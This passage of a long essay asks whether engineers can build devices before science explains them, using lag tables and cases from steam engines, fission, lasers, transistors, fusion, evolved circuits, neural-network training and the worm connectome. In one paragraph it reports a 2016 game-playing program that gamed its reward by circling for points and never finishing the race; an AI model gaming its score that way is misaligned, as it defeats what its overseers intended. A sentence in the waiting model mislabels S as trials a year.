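| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Air pressure, 1644 | +68 | Thermodynamics, 1850 | −138 |
| Watt's engine, 1775 | Boiling in a vacuum, 1757 | +18 | Thermodynamics, 1850 | −75 |
| Aeroplane, 1903 | Lilienthal's lift measurements, 1889 | +14 | Prandtl's wing theory, 1918 | −15 |
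| Telescope, 1608 | Della Porta on paired lenses, 1589 | +19 | Law of refraction, 1637 | −29 |
| Radio, 1895 | Hertz's waves, 1888 | +7 | Information theory, 1948 | −53 |
| Stored-program computer, 1948 | Turing's universal machine, 1936 | +12 | Theory of computational difficulty, 1965 | −17 |
| General anaesthesia, 1846 | Davy's report on pain, 1800 | +46 | Incomplete in 2026 | Beyond −180 |

In every row, the lag between theory and machine changes sign depending on which scientific work is counted as the theory. Two people could agree on all the dates and still disagree about whether science leads engineering, because one counts from Torricelli and the other from Clausius.

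Positive lags do not show that some science always comes first. Every device has some earlier fact that bears on it, so a rule that accepts any such fact will make every lag positive. Partial knowledge should count only if the builders used it, or at least could hardly have done without it. By that standard, the lag of +68 years for Newcomen is fairly secure and the +19 for the telescope is doubtful. A positive lag in the table also does not always mean that an explanation, or know-why, came first. Torricelli explained why suction works, but Lilienthal only recorded how much a wing lifts, and Davy only noticed that a gas dulls pain.

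The negative figures are also weak evidence, because they grow as the standard of explanation rises, and the figure for radio comes from a theory that does not explain the waves at all. A forecaster who takes a lag from the history of technology therefore has to apply the same standard to the mechanism being forecast. It would be inconsistent to count Newcomen's engine as explained in 1644, because people understood air pressure by then, but to count a brain mechanism as unexplained until every cell in it is accounted for.

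### Did older engineers have a science underneath?

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, rejects LeCun's comparison. He told VentureBeat that earlier engineering "was built atop natural science, so its underlying mechanisms were well understood". Engineers know how to dam a stream or a river, he argues, because the same basic theory applies at either size. But he says large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate".

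This account credits the older engineers with more understanding than they had. The Quanta Magazine column *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* points out that people built and sailed ships for millennia before mathematicians wrote down the equations for the flow of real fluids in the nineteenth century. The model steam engine that Watt studied failed because its maker had shrunk a working design, and nobody could explain the failure until Watt investigated. The Wrights designed their wings from measurements, without a theory that explained lift.

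Gilbert has a point about what those builders knew. Newcomen's engine had a few parts whose jobs he had chosen, and a simple multiplication gave its force. A neural network gets its abilities from training, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the output improves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said of such a system that "we did not build the thing", and that his team had built a process that builds it. The developers understand the arithmetic of every step in that process, but they can predict much less from it about what the finished network will do than Newcomen could predict about his piston from air pressure. Anaesthesia may be the closer precedent, since anaesthetists also know what they administer and what generally follows but cannot trace all the steps in between.

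But the objection does not support the claim that engineers must understand a mechanism before they can build it. If deep learning rests on less science than the steam engine did, then engineers have built working systems with even less understanding of why they work than Newcomen had of his engine. That lack of understanding is a good reason to worry, as Rahimi did, about whether people can rely on those systems, but it gives little reason to expect that nobody can build the next one.

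## Which technologies could not be built until the science was done?

Some twentieth-century devices, such as the nuclear reactor, depended so heavily on a particular scientific finding that it is hard to see how people could have built them without it. They are the best evidence for Allen and Greaves's claim that understanding has to come before building. Steam engines and aeroplanes, by contrast, worked before anyone had a full theory of them.

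One way to tell whether a technology needed the science first is to ask whether people could have found it by trial and error. They would need a starting point, such as a material or effect they could come across without the theory. They would also need feedback, so that a nearly right attempt worked noticeably better than a badly wrong one. Brewers had both, since wet grain ferments by itself and anyone can taste which batch is better.

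### Four years of unrecognised fission

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction would be possible if some element gave off two neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, for each one it absorbed. According to a chronology by Atomic Archive, his idea became a secret British patent in 1935, before anyone had discovered fission. Szilard tested several elements without success. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty, which held the patent, that there no longer seemed any point in keeping it secret.

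By then physicists had been splitting uranium for four years without knowing it. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) recounts how Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and found a confusing mixture of radioactive products, which Fermi took for elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that he had not ruled out the nucleus breaking into large pieces, but Fermi did not follow this up. Physicists believed that a neutron could not knock anything larger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. George Gamow's successful theory of radioactive decay supported this belief, since it implied that uranium should split into equal halves only 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as often as it ejects an alpha particle.

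In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin showed that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, which has only about 60 per cent as many protons as uranium. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained how the nucleus could split. They pictured it as a drop of liquid in which electrical repulsion between the protons almost cancels the surface tension, so that one extra neutron can make the drop wobble, stretch and divide.

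An experiment had therefore produced fission by accident, and physicists had missed it partly because of an accepted theory. Nobody could use fission until someone recognised it. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot and two colleagues found that each split releases several neutrons, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear fission discovered*. This was the property Szilard had been looking for. Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, six and a half years after the barium result.

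Even here the builders had only a partial explanation, because physicists did not have the modern theory of the force that holds nuclei together until the 1970s.

### Could anyone have found the bomb by trial and error?

Glassmakers used uranium to colour glass yellow and green for about a century without any sign that it could be made into an explosive. The most important atoms for an explosive are uranium-235, a slightly lighter form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. Separating it takes a huge industrial effort, which nobody would make without a reason.

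In 1939 Rudolf Peierls published a theory of the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He put no numbers into it because the measurements were too rough, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Early in 1940 Frisch asked him what would happen to a large lump of pure uranium-235. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) warned that a lump above a critical size would explode, whereas a smaller one would be "absolutely safe". They estimated the critical mass at about a pound, far below the roughly 50 kilograms a bare sphere needs, but they were right that a threshold existed.

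Because of that threshold, a near miss gives an experimenter almost nothing to improve on. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the expected length of a chain is:

fissions per chain = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If each fission causes an average of 0.9 more (k = 0.9), a chain contains ten fissions on average. At k = 0.99 it contains a hundred, which together release a few billionths of a joule. At k = 2, about 81 generations are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, which takes less than a millionth of a second and releases more energy than the Hiroshima bomb. A tinkerer who had made a lump slightly too small would therefore have had no sign that it was close to exploding.

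Fermi's team could tell how close they were to a working reactor because they knew what to measure. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history, describes how they built a pile of graphite bricks and uranium in layers. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and each morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity and plotted the result against the number of layers. In theory the result should fall to zero at the critical size, so they extended the line to predict which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. The pile reached that point earlier than planned, at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. With the control strips out, k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one,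 was about 1.0006. On the first day the pile produced about half a watt.

Fermi's team had built 30 preliminary piles, according to EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction*, and had to find graphite and uranium free of impurities that would absorb neutrons. This work involved plenty of trial and error, but the team already had a theory of chain reactions and instruments that could count neutrons.

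Fission is therefore strong evidence that some devices can't be built until someone has explained the science. It does not support Allen and Greaves's reason, which was complexity, because the Hiroshima bomb was mechanically simple. It fired one piece of uranium into another. People needed the theory because the material was hidden and the effect had a threshold, and a complicated mechanism may have neither feature. Animal emotions, for instance, arose through natural selection, a kind of trial and error that usually depends on partial versions being useful. A forecaster who cites the bomb as a precedent for a brain mechanism has to show that partial versions of that mechanism would be useless.

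### The laser's forty-three years

In 1917 Albert Einstein published the idea of stimulated emission. Light of the right frequency can make an atom that has absorbed energy drop to a lower energy state and emit more light, in step with the light that reached it. Theodore Maiman built the first laser 43 years later, in May 1960. He put a ruby rod with silvered ends inside a coiled flash lamp made for photographers.

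For light to grow stronger as it passes through a material, more of the atoms must be in the excited state than in the lower one, because atoms in the lower state absorb it. Heating cannot bring this about. At any steady temperature:

excited atoms ÷ unexcited atoms = e^(−energy gap ÷ heat energy)

For ruby's red light at room temperature, the energy gap is about 69 times the heat energy (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature), which leaves one excited atom for every 10³⁰ unexcited ones. At the temperature of the Sun's surface, there would be about three excited atoms for every hundred unexcited ones, and excited atoms could not outnumber unexcited ones at any temperature. Nearly everything people had learned about making light, from fires to filaments, involved making something hotter, so it would have led them away from the laser.

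The laser is still a weaker case than the bomb, because someone experimenting with sparks in 1900 could have made one by accident. A fast electric discharge through nitrogen, or even air, can produce a laser pulse without mirrors, and amateurs have made such lasers from metal foil and a high-voltage supply since the 1970s. But the pulse is ultraviolet and lasts a few billionths of a second, so an experimenter with no reason to look for it would probably have missed it, much as Fermi missed fission.

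For most of those 43 years, physicists had the explanation but lacked a design that combined Einstein's effect, stimulated emission, with the feedback that radio engineers used in their oscillators. The first laser used an artificial ruby and an electronic flash lamp. Jewellers had sold artificial rubies since the early 1900s, and photographers had used electronic flash since the 1930s. Charles Townes and his colleagues used stimulated emission to amplify microwaves in 1954, and in 1958 Townes and Arthur Schawlow described how to do the same with light by sending it back and forth between mirrors. The lag between their 1958 paper and the first laser was two years.

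### Theory and experiment at Bell Labs

A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current, so it can amplify the signal. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) examines how researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, came to invent the transistor.

Transistors contain semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals. Early radio makers had found by experiment that a fine wire touching certain crystals passes current more easily in one direction than the other. In the 1920s vacuum tubes increasingly replaced these crystals. Nelson writes that this was largely because engineers understood the tubes better and could see how to improve them. Some researchers hoped to make a crystal amplify by adding a grid, as inventors had done with the tube, but the crystal's active region was too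 thin for one.

By 1945, Bell's researchers could draw on Alan Wilson's 1931 quantum theory of semiconductors, and metallurgists could make very pure crystals and add measured traces of other elements. William Shockley used an extension of Wilson's theory to calculate that an external electric field should control the current in a crystal strongly enough to amplify a signal. In experiments in 1946 and 1947, the effect was at most about a thousandth of the predicted size, and it sometimes went in the wrong direction.

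John Bardeen suggested that Shockley's amplifier had failed because electrons were trapped at the crystal's surface. While testing this idea, he and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a piece of germanium and found that current through one increased the current through the other. They had been looking for an amplifier, but the one they found, the point-contact transistor, worked on a different principle from Shockley's.

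To explain it, the group had to consider charge carriers that most physicists had ignored. In some crystals the current consists mainly of electrons, and in others mainly of "holes", gaps that behave like positive charges. Each kind of crystal also has a few carriers of the opposite sort, and these minority carriers made the new device work. Once Shockley saw this, he designed a transistor with a thin layer of one kind of crystal between two of the other. Nelson says of this junction transistor that "the theory was the invention". Bell's researchers then built it, and Nelson dates the first reliable one to 1951.

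People could probably have found a solid-state amplifier by trial and error, without the theory, because crystals were in common use and even weak amplification is measurable. In 1922 the Soviet radio engineer Oleg Losev found that a zinc-oxide crystal could amplify radio signals, though he could not explain why. The junction transistor would have been much harder to find this way. Russell Ohl of Bell came across a single junction by accident in 1940, in a silicon ingot that had solidified unevenly, but nobody had a reason to make two junctions very close together until Shockley understood minority carriers.

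The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science and invention* uses Nelson's history as evidence against a strict progression from basic to applied research. The group built the point-contact transistor 16 years after Wilson's theory, but shortly before giving its own account of how the device worked. Nelson wrote in 1962 that the device still had no adequate quantitative theory.

### Steam tables and Parsons's turbine

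Charles Parsons's steam turbine of 1884 falls between the bomb and the bicycle in how much it depended on earlier science. In a turbine, steam spins a shaft directly instead of pushing a piston. The idea was very old. Hero of Alexandria described a ball that spun as steam escaped from it, and in 1629 Giovanni Branca published a design for a paddle wheel turned by a jet of steam. Many later inventors tried and failed to build a useful turbine.

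The difficulty was the speed of the steam. Steam that expands from a boiler to a condenser in one step can release about 500 kilojoules per kilogram, enough to accelerate it to about 1,000 metres a second. Blades have to move at a good fraction of the steam's speed to take up its energy efficiently, and wheels of the time would have flown apart at such speeds. Parsons let the steam expand in many small steps. Dividing the energy equally among n steps reduces the speed gained in each by a factor of √n, so 30 steps bring 1,000 metres a second down to about 180.

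Parsons credited the success of his steam turbine to the "data of the physicists", according to *The Steam Turbine* by Bill Hammack, an engineer who makes educational films. The data were tables of the properties of steam, which Henri Victor Regnault had recorded over nearly 30 years. From them Parsons could work out that a turbine was possible in principle before he built one. His turbine had 30 bladed wheels in a row, half turning with the shaft and half fixed to the casing. A piston engine stopped getting useful work from steam once the steam had expanded to about 16 times its original volume, whereas Parsons's turbine used an expansion of 479 times the volume of the water.

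Regnault's tables recorded how steam behaves without explaining why, so they resemble the Wrights' wind-tunnel results more than Meitner and Frisch's explanation. Trial and error might also have succeeded eventually, because toys like Hero's gave inventors a starting point and even a poorly designed turbine turns. But Parsons described the design as having "almost infinite complexity", with an enormous number of possible arrangements of wheels and blades. Hammack says that science shortened the search by helping Parsons rule out arrangements that could not work. Just as important, the tables gave Parsons a reason to persist where others had given up.

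### Fusion

Physicists understood the basic reactions of nuclear fusion before they discovered fission, yet people have used fission power since the 1950s and still have no fusion power stations. In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Arthur Eddington's 1920 proposal that stars turn hydrogen into helium. In 1934 physicists in Cambridge observed the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and in 1938 Arthur Ruhlig of the University of Michigan reported signs that deuterium also fuses with tritium, an even heavier form.

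Between 1943 and 1946, physicists working for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, measured how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. They found that, at the relevant energies, this reaction was about a hundred times as likely as fusion between two deuterium nuclei. Chadwick and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted this, because it depends on a coincidence between two energy levels. People have therefore known about both fusion and the best fuel for it since 1946.

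Fusion is harder to start than fission because hydrogen nuclei repel each other, while a neutron has no charge and can drift into a uranium nucleus at room temperature. Fusion fuel has to be at about 100 million degrees and stay dense enough for long enough. In 1952 American scientists met those conditions by using a fission bomb to set off a fusion explosion, but it took another 70 years to meet them under control.

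On 5 December 2022 researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers at a capsule of deuterium and tritium. Laser Focus World's *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (2022) reported that the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. By March 2026 the record was 8.6 megajoules, with a gain above 4, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. These gains are measured only against the laser energy that reaches the target. The laser system draws roughly 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so even the record shot released only about 3 per cent as much energy as the system drew. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, whereas the facility fires at most a few times a day.

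As of December 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that Helion Energy plans to supply Microsoft by 2028. Another company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building SPARC, a tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that confines hot fuel with magnets). In August 2026, Shankland wrote for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that it would start operating SPARC "in coming months" and expected the fuel to release more energy than goes into heating it. He acknowledged that only the National Ignition Facility had done that so far.

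### What were people waiting for?

Each lag below starts from the scientific finding needed to build the technology. The last column lists what seems to have taken most of the time after that.

| Device | Finding | First working device | Lag in years | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission reactor | Fission explained, 1939 | 1942 | Nearly 4 | Pure materials and money |
| Atomic bomb | Fission explained, 1939 | 1945 | About 6 | Producing uranium-235 and plutonium |
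| Laser | Stimulated emission, 1917 | 1960 | 43 | A workable design |
| Junction transistor | Role of minority carriers, 1948 | 1951 | 3 | Better crystals |
| Parsons's turbine | Regnault's first steam tables, 1847 | 1884 | 37 | A workable design |
| Fusion with a net gain | Deuterium–tritium rate, 1946 | 2022 | 76 | Lasers, targets and plasma physics |
| Fusion power station | Deuterium–tritium rate, 1946 | None by 2026 | 80 so far | Materials, tools, money and plasma physics |

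Allen and Greaves's argument covers only the wait for an explanation, so a forecaster still has to estimate how long the remaining work will take. Money can speed up some of that work. The American government spent $2 billion on the Manhattan Project (Manhattan Engineer District, *The First Pile*, 1946) and pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once. It is less clear that money would have produced a laser design in 1930, when nobody was looking for one.

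Fusion researchers have had to wait for both better tools and better science. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, called the physics "very straightforward" in Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) and said that creating the conditions was the hard part. Livermore had to build a series of ever larger lasers, which are still a constraint. Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy. Budil also recalled that John Nuckolls, who proposed the method in the 1960s, had predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough, but the successful shot took two million. Nuckolls understood the reaction but had only a very simple model of how the fuel would behave when the laser crushed it, so part of the wait was for a better explanation of that behavior.

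Shankland quotes the company's chief science officer as saying that experts who reviewed the early plans for SPARC worried only about whether anyone could build its magnets. The magnets use high-temperature superconductors, a class of materials discovered in 1986. Manufacturers learned to make these materials into long tapes without an agreed explanation of why they superconduct. The company tested a large prototype magnet in 2021. It has also needed a lot of money, and World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) lists three funding rounds since 2021 totaling about $3.7 billion.

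Tokamak researchers also worked without an explanation. In 1982 they found that the fuel suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating power passes a certain level, a state they call H-mode. They used H-mode for more than 40 years but struggled to predict the power it requires. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that physicists in Lausanne have now derived the threshold from a model of turbulence at the edge of the fuel and checked it against experiments. According to the model, ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, needs at least 43 megawatts, well below the planned 73. SPARC needs at least 26, slightly more than the 25 that Lee lists as its expected capacity. SPARC may be able to reach a net gain without H-mode, since Shankland says that stronger magnetic fields offer another route, and the company plans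 to find out which route works best by running the machine.

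## How do people build what they cannot explain, and where does that stop working?

Tokamak researchers could use H-mode without being able to explain it because they could raise the heating power, measure how well the fuel held its heat and keep the settings that worked. Engineers have improved catapults, water wheels and propellers in much the same way. They can also let an automatic procedure choose among designs, or try to copy something that already works.

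### Changing one thing at a time

In parameter variation, an engineer changes one feature of a design, holds the others fixed and measures the result. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* traces the method to Greek military engineers, who varied the dimensions of their catapults to find the best ones. Hansen thinks engineers have relied on it because it lets them solve a complex problem without completely understanding it.

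The English engineer John Smeaton applied it to water wheels in experiments published in 1759. A stream turns an undershot wheel by pushing on blades at the bottom. Water pours into an overshot wheel near the top, and its weight carries that side down. People had used water wheels since ancient times without knowing how much of the water's power the wheels captured. In 1704 the French mathematician Antoine Parent had calculated that an undershot wheel could capture at most 4/27 of the water's power, or about 15 per cent.

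Baracca (2023), in *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency*, describes how Smeaton proceeded. He built a model about a metre tall that lifted a weight by a rope over a pulley. This let him measure what went in and what came out in the same way:

power = weight × height ÷ time

He measured the input by the weight of the water and the height it fell, and the output by the weight on the rope and the height it rose. He loaded the wheel with one weight after another until he found the load and speed that gave the greatest output. Then he changed the flow of water and began again.

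Smeaton found that the overshot wheel did about twice as much work as the undershot wheel, though he admitted that someone "reasoning without experiment" might expect them to do equally well, since the same water falls the same distance. The overshot wheel delivered roughly two thirds of the water's power. The undershot wheel delivered roughly a third, which was still about double Parent's limit. Smeaton explained the difference by saying that water loses part of its power when it strikes a blade and changes shape. *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)* argues that he was doing more than blindly trying settings, because his experiments also tested hypotheses and produced general maxims. But he measured the difference before he could explain it, and millers could use the result with or without an explanation. By 1808 undershot wheels had become rare in England, according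 to an engineer whom Baracca quotes.

Aeroplane propellers had more features to vary. Engineers could try to calculate a propeller's performance by treating each slice of the blade as a small wing, but the calculation needed several corrections, and *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* called the state of those corrections "far from satisfactory". William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University therefore tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926 (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*).

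Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first 48 propellers, wooden models three feet across. He chose three values of pitch, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through air as a screw cuts through wood. He also chose two ways of varying the pitch along the blade, two blade widths, two outlines and two cross-sections, which gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The models include 24 pairs that differ only in blade width, so Durand and Lesley could see what width did and whether its effect depended on the other features.

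They ran each model in a wind tunnel and measured its thrust, the twisting force needed to turn it, its speed of rotation, and the speed and density of the air. From these they could calculate:

efficiency = thrust × air speed ÷ power supplied

To apply the results to full-sized propellers, they compared propellers at the same value of another ratio:

air speed ÷ (turns per second × diameter)

Durand tested four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across. When this ratio was the same, their suitably scaled measurements of thrust and twisting force nearly matched. The team later tested five full-sized propellers on an aeroplane. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, Durand and Lesley reported efficiencies close to those of the models, but thrust and power were 6 to 10 per cent higher than the models had predicted. Aircraft designers used the catalogue of results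 for many years.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, analysed these tests in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He saw parameter variation as a way for engineers to get the data they need when they lack an adequate theory. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, he said "you have to look hard" to find theory that was well worked out before the practice. He borrowed the psychologist Donald Campbell's phrase "blind variation and selective retention" to describe how engineers acquire entirely new knowledge. By "blind" he meant that engineers cannot foresee the outcome of a trial, although they think carefully about what to try.

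Durand and Lesley still depended on some theory. They knew which ratio to hold constant when they changed the size of a propeller, and they had good reasons to test blade width rather than varnish colour. Such knowledge matters more as the number of features grows. Twenty features with two settings each have more than a million combinations, which is far too many propellers to carve from wood.

### Letting a procedure choose

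A computer can make and judge far more variations than a person can. The designer supplies a range of possible designs and a rule for scoring them. One common procedure starts with a batch of random designs, scores each one and discards the worst. It then copies the best with small random changes, sometimes mixing parts of two designs, and repeats the cycle without anyone having to know why the surviving designs work.

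In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used such a procedure to create a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used a chip that software can rewire, and limited the procedure to a 100-cell corner of it. The procedure tested 50 designs at a time for about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The resulting circuit separated the tones almost perfectly without a clock, which an engineer would normally use to time the signals.

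Thompson found that the circuit used only about a third of the cells. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them, presumably because they affected their neighbours through some physical side effect. It also worked less well when moved to a different part of the same chip, and outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. The circuit is good evidence against the building claim, since Thompson made a working device he could not fully explain. It also supports the reliability claim, because nobody could have predicted from its design that moving it would cause errors.

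Training a neural network uses a more efficient version of this idea. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, the training program calculates a slope, which is how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

An engineer who varied a million weights one at a time would need a million tests to find all the slopes. Backpropagation, the standard method, finds them all in one backward pass, with roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. Training can therefore handle far more features than Durand and Lesley could, provided someone can write a score that changes smoothly as the weights change.

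Writing a score that rewards the intended behaviour is also hard. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for the points it scored. The program found a lagoon where its boat could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Engineers who wanted to produce emotion-like control by training would need tasks in which such control improves the score, unless the control arises as a by-product, as representations of emotion have in language models.

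### Copying a worm

People might hope to copy a working original without understanding it, as Cannon proposed to do with the human brain. The best test so far is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It is about a millimetre long, and the usual form, a hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons.

John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. They cut worms into thousands of very thin slices, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one picture to the next. The diagram included about 5,000 chemical connections between neurons, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 direct electrical links.

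Forty years later, researchers can simulate parts of the worm's behaviour, mainly crawling and steering. In one of the most complete attempts, published in 2024, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues used a model of 136 neurons to control a simulated body with muscles. The virtual worm zigzagged towards an attractive target, much as real worms approach food. This is still well short of simulating a worm that also feeds, sleeps, lays eggs and learns.

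The wiring diagram lacked much of what a simulation needs. An electron microscope picture shows that one neuron touches another, but usually not whether the first excites or inhibits the second, or how strongly. It also doesn't show how a neuron responds to the signals it receives. Many of the worm's neurons respond in a graded way instead of firing the all-or-nothing pulses familiar from larger animals, so modellers could not just use a standard neuron model. Zhao and colleagues had to train the connection strengths until their model's activity resembled recordings from live worms.

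Some signals don't travel through the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton reported stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recording how the others responded. Across more than 23,000 pairs, the responses often differed from what a modeller would expect from the wiring. One reason was that neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells those neurons do not touch.

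This gap matters a great deal for copying emotion-like control. A worm on food switches between roaming and staying in one place, and each state lasts for minutes. In 2013 Steven Flavell and colleagues showed that serotonin prolongs staying and a neuropeptide prolongs roaming. A simulation of only the wired connections would therefore leave out part of what keeps the worm in each state.

Training can fill some of these gaps. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues simulated the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from the fly's wiring diagram and estimated their unknown strengths by training the network to detect motion in videos. The simulated neurons behaved much like the real neurons measured in 26 earlier studies. The modellers had to know what this part of the brain does so that they could choose a training task, but they did not need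 a full theory of fly vision. Choosing a task for an emotion is harder because an emotion affects many kinds of behaviour at once.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued that it is easier to invent a mechanism than to figure out how an existing one works. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, he imagined a series of simple machines whose behaviour an onlooker might describe in psychological terms.

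One vehicle has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the same side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light and the left wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. It slows down as it reaches darker places. An onlooker might say it is afraid of light.

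If Braitenberg crosses the wires, each sensor drives the opposite wheel. The vehicle now turns towards the lamp, speeds up as it approaches and runs into it, so it looks aggressive. The geometry is simple:

turning rate = (right wheel speed − left wheel speed) ÷ distance between wheels

Suppose a vehicle's wheels are 10 centimetres apart, with the left running at 8 centimetres a second and the right at 5. Its turning rate is −0.3 radians a second, or about 17 degrees a second to the right. Crossing the wires swaps the two speeds, so the vehicle turns left at the same rate.

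Braitenberg then uncrosses the wires and makes light slow the motors instead of speeding them up. This vehicle turns towards the lamp and stops facing it, which he calls love. Its wires follow the same paths as the fearful vehicle's, so someone who didn't know whether each wire excites or inhibits could not tell from a wiring diagram whether the vehicle would flee from a lamp or stop in front of it. People who worked from the worm's wiring diagram had the same problem with thousands of connections.

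Braitenberg called the general principle the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". An inventor starts with the parts and can work out, or just watch, what they do together. Someone who observes only the behaviour has to find experiments that rule out all but one of the many mechanisms that could produce it. He added that observers tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is.

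Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the uphill half of this law in a 2017 paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. They knew every connection and could record every signal, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. A standard method in neuroscience is to destroy a small part of the brain and see what goes wrong, so they disabled the transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential for only one game. These transistors do general jobs that the game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call them, for example, Donkey Kong transistors. None of the methods that Jonas and Kording tried satisfactorily explained how the chip works.

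A small team of engineers designed that chip, so inventing it was easier than analysing it. But because they understood transistors and logic well, the chip isn't evidence that people could have invented it without that understanding. Braitenberg's inventor can also accept any interesting behaviour that results. Engineers who have to reproduce a particular animal's behaviour lose much of that freedom, and the more exact the replica has to be, the more analysis they have to do first.

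The fearful vehicle does not have emotion-like control as defined here, because its "fear" stops as soon as the light does and it has no other priorities to reorder. But Braitenberg's argument still applies fairly well to a forecast about emotion-like control, because the definition specifies only what a state has to do, and engineers can choose how to achieve it.

### How long should inventors wait for a theory?

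A simple model shows when inventors would do better to wait for science. Let p be the chance that a single trial works, and let N be the expected number of trials before one does. The inventor always makes the first trial, and with probability 1 − p has to start again. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. At r trials a year:

expected wait without a theory = 1/(pr)

Now suppose that scientists need S years to produce a theory, and that the theory multiplies the chance of success by k because inventors can stop trying things that won't work. If the inventors do nothing until the theory arrives:

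expected wait with a theory = S + 1/(kpr)

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that one trial in a thousand works (p = 0.001), that the theory makes success ten times as likely (k = 10) and that it takes 15 years (S = 15).

| Trials a year | No theory | Wait for the theory, then search | Search at once, then use the theory | Chance of success before the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 years | 17 years | 11.5 years | 53% |
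| 500 | 2 years | 15.2 years | 2 years | 99.9% |

Waiting for the theory is slightly quicker than searching without one at 50 trials a year but far slower at 500, even though the theory is just as good and arrives on the same date. Waiting is quicker only if S, the number of trials a year, is less than (1 − 1/k)/(pr), which is 60 with these figures.

Inventors don't have to choose, however, and they usually do best if they start at once and use the theory if it arrives before they succeed. Let q be the chance that every trial fails during the S years, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself rS times. The expected wait is then approximately:

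(1 − q)/(pr) + q/(kpr)

The last column of the table shows 1 − q, the chance of a negative lag. Even at 50 trials a year, the device is slightly more likely than not to come before its theory.

So a forecaster needs to know how fast people can run trials as well as how fast science is advancing. Durand and Lesley tested about a dozen propellers a year, while Thompson's procedure tested about 250,000 circuits in under a month. Software that controls a simulated animal can be tested quickly, but training a very large AI system is expensive, and a robot can run only a limited number of trials a day. Drug developers search both with and without a known target in the body.

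The model treats every trial as independent, but people learn from their failures, and in parameter variation one trial guides the next. It therefore underestimates how well people can work without a theory. It also assumes that inventors will recognise a success, which Fermi did not do when he split uranium, and this leads it to overestimate their chances. If p is practically zero, as it was for an atomic bomb, no realistic number of trials is enough and inventors have to wait for a theory. The model also treats S as fixed, although a working device often gives scientists a reason to study it and something to study.

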